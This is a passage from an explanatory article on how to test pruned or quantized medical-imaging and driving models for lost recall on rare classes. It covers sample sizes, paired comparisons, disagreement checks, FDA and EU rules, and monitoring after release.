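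Some evidence on handing cases to people is more encouraging. Iofinova and colleagues found that having people label the images their face classifiers were most uncertain about reduced bias in the sparsest networks. The NHS trial of chest X-ray software tested a similar approach, in which the software would clear normal X-rays and radiologists would read the rest. However, the software wrongly cleared 31 X-rays with significant findings, which no radiologist would have read in live use.

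A second opinion also helps only if it is more accurate than the first. The uncompressed ResNet-50 that Holste and colleagues trained on chest X-rays failed on nearly every image from its rarest classes, so sending it images of a rare disease would achieve almost nothing. A person can be wrong too, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin.

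## Testing a small model before it is deployed

None of these remedies guarantees that a small model keeps its performance on rare classes, so engineers have to measure the loss for each model before release. The tests take few resources to run, but it is hard to find enough rare cases for meaningful results.

### A test procedure

1. Decide which classes and conditions matter, and how much recall each can lose before the model is unacceptable.
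2. Finish the compression, then set a threshold for each class on held-out images that are not in the test set.
3. Run the finished model on the device it will use, at the precision it will use.
4. Record recall and false alarms for every class, with the number of cases behind each figure.
5. Run the original model on the same images and count the cases that compression gained and lost in each class.
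6. Repeat the comparison on unusual scenes, such as night driving or X-rays from an older machine.

The first two steps come before any test result because an engineer who has seen the results can adjust the rules to suit them. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true recall of 80% on a rare disease and make independent errors on 55 test cases. The best of the ten will score about 88% by luck. An engineer who picks that version because of its test score, and reports that score, will overstate its recall by about eight percentage points.

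### The model that will run

A network is usually modified between training and use in the clinic or the car. Pruning, retraining, conversion to INT8 and the device's software can each change its scores. Alnemari and colleagues conclude that engineers have to validate a model at its final size. Engineers also have to validate it at its final precision and on the hardware that will run it. A simple check is to run a few hundred images on both the workstation and the device and compare the scores image by image. This also catches differences in image preparation, such as another method of shrinking photographs.

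Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that companies describe any difference between the version they tested and the version they release, and assess how it might affect safety. This would apply to a company that tested a 32-bit network and released an INT8 copy.

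Decision thresholds need to be reset after compression even when accuracy barely changes. In Kotla and Gomez's mammography experiment (*Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*), converting a Wide ResNet-50 to INT8 lowered its accuracy only from 69.5% to 68.5%, but its F1 score fell from 65.1 to 51.5. If F1 treats cancer as the positive class, as is usual, the INT8 network correctly flagged roughly 40% fewer cancers, while also raising fewer false alarms. A vision transformer's F1 score fell from 61.3 to 23.7. Kotla and Gomez suggest recalibrating both networks, but that would recover only part of the loss, because the networks had also become worse at ranking the images by likelihood of cancer.

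### What 55 cases can show

The NIH-CXR-LT test set has 21,081 X-rays, and its rarest class, calcification of the aorta, appears in 55 of them, according to Khalid and colleagues. If a model finds 44 of the 55, its measured recall $r$ is 80%. With $n$ cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}} = \pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{55}} \approx \pm\,0.11$$

The true recall for the rare class could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. For a class with 8,015 test images, such as "No Finding", the margin of error at the same measured recall would be under 1 percentage point. Nearly all the uncertainty in a comparison of rare and common classes comes from the rare ones.

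Detecting a difference between two models takes far more cases. If each model has its own test set, the number of positive cases that each set needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)\right]}{(r_1 - r_2)^2}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two true recalls, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For recalls of 80% and 70%, $n$ is about 290. At the frequency of aortic calcification in NIH-CXR-LT, a hospital would need about 111,000 X-rays to collect that many cases, or twice as many X-rays if each model were tested on a separate set. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 cases for each model.

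Testing every class also raises the chance of a false alarm. If compression harmed no class and the tests were independent, testing 20 classes at a 5% significance level would still give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter level of 0.25% for each class lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the 290 cases needed to about 550. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to specify in advance how they will handle multiple tests. One option is to name a few critical diseases beforehand, test those formally and report results for the rest with their margins of error.

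Wrong labels also limit how accurately a test can measure performance. If 5 of the 55 X-rays do not really show the disease, a perfect model would score 50 out of 55, or 91%. Having several radiologists re-read the positive cases of a rare disease is worthwhile because there are so few. The FDA draft recommends that annotators work without seeing one another's decisions.

### Comparing both models on the same images

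If two models are tested on separate sets of images, some of the difference between their scores comes from the images, since one set may contain harder cases. Testing both models on the same images removes that source of noise. The difference then depends only on the cases that one model finds and the other misses.

Suppose the original model finds 44 of the 55 cases and the compressed one finds 38 of those 44 and no others, so compression lost six cases and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, all six changes would go in the same direction only 3% of the time, so the drop is significant at the 5% level in a paired test. If the 44 and 38 came from two separate sets of 55 cases, the p-value would be about 0.19, which is not significant. Five losses and no gains would not be significant even in the paired test.

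The benefit of a paired test depends on how similar the two models' errors are. The table shows how many positive cases the test needs to detect a fall in recall from 80% to 70%.

| Cases only the original finds | Cases only the small model finds | Positive cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | About 80 |
| 12% | 2% | About 110 |
| 24% | 14% | About 300 |

In the last row, the two models' errors are unrelated, so pairing only removes the need for a second test set. A pruned or quantized copy usually makes many of the same errors as its original, so it belongs near the top of the table. A small network trained separately shares fewer errors with the large one, so testing it requires more cases.

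Finding no significant loss is weak evidence of safety. If compression loses 2 of the 55 cases and gains 2 others, measured recall does not change, but the margin of error is still about 7 points either way. It is more useful to test whether the loss is smaller than the clinic has decided it can accept. If that limit is 5 points, the engineer has to show that the whole margin lies below 5, and here it extends to about 7. The FDA draft similarly compares the end of the confidence interval with an accuracy goal fixed in advance, and says that conclusions from an estimate alone are not generally acceptable in the main analysis.

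### What pooling hides

Pooling several rare diseases gives more test cases but can hide which disease the model has become worse at detecting. Suppose five diseases have 60 test cases each, and compression cuts recall for one of them from 80% to 40% while the other four stay at 80%. Pooled recall falls from 80% to 72%. With 300 cases, an engineer might well detect the drop, but would not know that it came entirely from one disease. A gain on another disease could also cancel out a smaller loss.

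Pooling results across hospitals can hide a loss in the same way. Suppose 200 patients with the disease come from a large hospital where recall stays at 85% after compression, and 50 come from a small clinic where it falls from 70% to 50%. Pooled recall falls only from 82% to 78%, but at the clinic, where a portable model is most likely to run, the compressed model misses 10 more of the 50 patients.

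Pooling data from several sites can make a model look better than it is at any one of them. If most of the sick patients come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, a model that only recognises the first hospital's X-ray machine will rank the sick above the healthy. The FDA draft warns about this kind of shortcut and notes that test data with the same flaw can hide it. It recommends test data from sites not used in development, and suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be enough for validation.

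A sensible compromise is to use the pooled result, which has enough cases to show that something went wrong, and then use the per-class and per-site counts to decide where to look. These counts can guide the search even when they are too small to prove anything alone.

### Unusual scenes

Tests on ordinary images miss much of the harm from compression. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues found this with low-contrast photographs, and Cygert and Czyżewski found it with simulated weather. A test set for a car therefore needs images labeled for darkness, rain, glare and partly hidden objects, and a test set for a clinic needs images from different machines, with varied patient positions and image quality.

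Few test examples remain when a class is combined with a condition. If a test set has 300 motorcycles and a tenth of them are in the rain, recall on motorcycles in the rain is measured on 30 examples and is uncertain by about 14 percentage points. Engineers can collect more scenes of motorcycles in the rain, or add artificial rain to the other 270 examples. Artificial rain makes a paired comparison easy, because both models see the same motorcycle with and without it, but it may not look like real rain.

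Some medical software has a filter that rejects poor images before they reach the model, which can make the model look more accurate than it is. The FDA draft gives the example of two skin-disease apps with the same model, one of which rejects more photographs and so appears more accurate. Some of the rejected photographs may be good pictures of difficult cases. Suppose a filter rejects 5 of 55 cases and the model finds 42 of the remaining 50. Its recall appears to be 84%, but if it would have missed the five rejected cases, its recall on all 55 is 76%. The draft recommends reporting this worst case.

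### Checks that need no labels

Hospitals and carmakers have far more images than labels, but an engineer can run the original and compressed models on unlabelled images and list the ones on which the two models' predictions differ. These images are much like the pruning-identified exemplars described earlier.

The list of disagreements is useful for rare classes because it includes every case lost to compression, meaning every case the original model flagged and the compressed model did not. Suppose the two models read 20,000 archived X-rays. The original flags 180 for hernia, the compressed model flags 150, and they agree on 130 of these, which leaves 70 disagreements for a radiologist to read. If the radiologist finds 8 hernias that only the original flagged and 1 that only the compressed model flagged, compression has lost a net 7 cases. Chance alone would produce a split at least this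 uneven about 4% of the time. The radiologist reads 70 images instead of 20,000 and still finds every hernia lost to compression, apart from any they misread.

Kotla and Gomez tested a finer measure of disagreement, which compares the models' probabilities instead of their decisions. If $p$ and $q$ are the lists of class probabilities from the 32-bit and INT8 models, the cosine similarity is

$$\text{sim}(p,q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

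which is 1 when the two lists are identical. If the original gives a breast lump a 90% probability of being malignant and the INT8 model gives it 40%, the similarity is 0.64. They treated predictions below 0.8 as unreliable.

They trained each of four networks three times to classify masses and calcifications in mammograms as malignant or benign. The 384 test images give 1,152 predictions per network over the three runs. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

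| Network | Predictions below 0.8 | INT8 accuracy on these | INT8 accuracy on the rest | Share of all INT8 errors that fall below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 123 | 30.1% | 70.8% | 22% |
| VGG-16 | 56 | 28.6% | 72.4% | 12% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 211 | 44.5% | 73.9% | 32% |
| ViT-B/16 | 114 | 26.3% | 69.6% | 21% |

The low-similarity predictions were much less accurate for every network. Similarity also separated accurate from inaccurate predictions better than the INT8 model's own confidence did. Kotla and Gomez found that the ResNet-50's accuracy differed by 30.3 points between the quarter of predictions with the lowest similarity and the other three-quarters. Splitting by confidence gave a difference of 17.4 points. For VGG-16 the advantage was small, with a difference of 20.6 points for similarity and 18.8 for confidence.

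Much of this result follows from having only two classes. A similarity below 0.8 nearly always means that the two models chose opposite answers, so exactly one is right. Their accuracies on these images should therefore add up to about 100%, and they do. The original and INT8 models score 70.1% and 30.7% for the ResNet-50, and 74.5% and 25.5% for the vision transformer. The finding is therefore largely that the original is usually right when the models contradict each other. This is useful, but a plain list of contradictions would show most of it. The threshold also misses contradictions near the borderline. If the original gives 55% for malignant and INT8 gives 45%, the decision flips even though the similarity is 0.98.

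When a model scores many findings, the cosine similarity between its scores before and after compression can hide a change in a rare finding. Suppose a chest X-ray model scores an image 0.8 for fluid around the lungs and 0.3 for hernia, and compression lowers the hernia score to 0.05. The similarity is still about 0.96, although the hernia score has probably dropped below any sensible threshold. For rare diseases, engineers should compare the scores one finding at a time.

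The larger weakness of all such checks is that they cannot find errors the two models share. In the mammography study, the INT8 networks were right on only 74% to 78% of the images where their output's similarity to the original's was above 0.95. The original must have been wrong on nearly all the rest of those images too. Between 68% and 88% of all INT8 errors were outside the group the method marked as unreliable. Measuring shared misses for a rare disease requires labelled cases, which a hospital can sometimes find by searching later CT reports for the name of the disease.

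The check also needs the original model, which is usually too big for the device, so it is best run on a workstation before release. Kotla and Gomez suggest using the check there to tell a clinic what share of its images fall below the threshold, so the clinic can judge whether that is acceptable.

### What the FDA asks for

In its draft guidance, the FDA asks companies for a plan to analyse subgroups of patients, including those defined by sex, age, race, disease variables, hospital site and equipment brand. A rare disease subtype could count as a subgroup. A subgroup needs enough cases for a formal statistical test only if the company makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise, the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients so that the results are meaningful. A company could therefore follow the guidance while reporting recall of 80% on 20 cases of a rare disease, with a margin of error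 of 18 percentage points.

The FDA issued the draft in January 2025 and has not yet finalized it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even the final version would only make recommendations, and companies could use another approach that meets the law. On 30 September 2025, the agency also requested comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, describes that request as neither guidance nor a policy change.

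FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) sets binding requirements, but only for programs that take measurements from medical images, starting with one that estimates how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. The test set must be independent of the training data and contain enough cases from important groups, including patients with other diseases and images from different equipment, to give a confidence interval for each. Labelling must also describe situations in which the software may fail. These requirements are close to the per-class reporting that a rare disease needs, but they do not apply to classifiers that detect diseases.

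Compressing the model in a product already on sale changes the product. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe planned changes in its original application, with the method for testing them and an assessment of their effects. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A company that expects to release a smaller version could include the paired per-class test in such a plan, with a limit on how much performance may drop for each disease.

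None of these documents requires a company to compare the compressed model with its original, class by class. The FDA draft calls for a comparator on the same patients, but its examples are a clinician, another validated device or standard care. Those comparators make sense for deciding whether a product is good enough to sell, but a company that compresses its network before applying does not have to test whether a larger or better-compressed version would have found more of the rare cases.

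### Europe and the rules for cars

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to use test data representative of the people on whom the system will be used, to test against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, and to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state its performance for specific groups of people, but the Act has no equivalent requirement for each disease. A substantial change to a system after its assessment requires a new assessment, but whether compression is substantial would depend on the case.

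These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle-approval law.

Two voluntary standards cover this kind of failure in driving. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as when a detector works as designed but fails to recognise a stroller. Engineers following it classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, then try to reduce the number of unknown hazardous ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar thinking to AI components, from the training data to monitoring on the road. Both standards describe a process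 and leave acceptable error rates to the manufacturer, so neither sets a minimum recall for motorcycles or children.

Approval tests on a track have one advantage over software tests because the finished car necessarily runs the compressed model. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, testers place a car, a motorcycle and a pedestrian target in the vehicle's path, so the tests would reveal a complete failure to detect motorcycles. A handful of runs with standard targets could easily miss a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, and would not test whether the model detects strollers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal approval test examines the perception software before it goes on the road.

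### Watching a model after release

A clinic that takes 100 X-rays a day, 250 days a year, will see about 25 cases a year of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. After a year, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Collecting 290 cases would take nearly twelve years, and the clinic would have replaced the software several times by then. Ten clinics that pooled their results would have 250 cases a year and a margin of error of 5 points, but the pooled figure would hide differences between the clinics.

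Those figures also hold only if somebody learns of every miss. At 80% recall the clinic misses five cases a year among roughly 25,000 X-rays. A radiologist who re-reads a random 2% of the X-rays that the software called negative will find one of those cases about once in ten years. Re-reading the X-rays that scored just below the rare disease's threshold would find more for the same effort. So would having the original model read stored images on a server overnight and reviewing only those on which the two models disagree.

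Counting the alerts for each class is a faster way to detect a change because it requires no labels. If the software usually raises 20 hernia alerts a month, most of them false, and raises five after an update, something has changed. A steady count doesn't rule out a change, because the model could be flagging different patients.

The FDA draft recommends watching for changes in the patients, disease prevalence, the images and how staff use the software. It notes that people are less likely to notice a decline in performance when a process is highly automated, as it is when software clears normal X-rays on its own. The FDA does not generally require a monitoring plan for most devices that reach the market by showing equivalence to an existing product. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but people may never recognize a missed finding as a malfunction if the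 patient is diagnosed a year later.

Driving fleets encounter more rare events because they cover so many miles, and outsiders sometimes see the failures too, as when Texas officials counted Waymo's illegal passes of stopped school buses. Such counts can show that a problem exists long before they can show that an update has fixed it. If a car passes stopped buses illegally in 1% of encounters, engineers need about 300 encounters in a row without a violation after the update to say with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below 1%. They have to restart the count with each software version that might change how the car recognises a bus.
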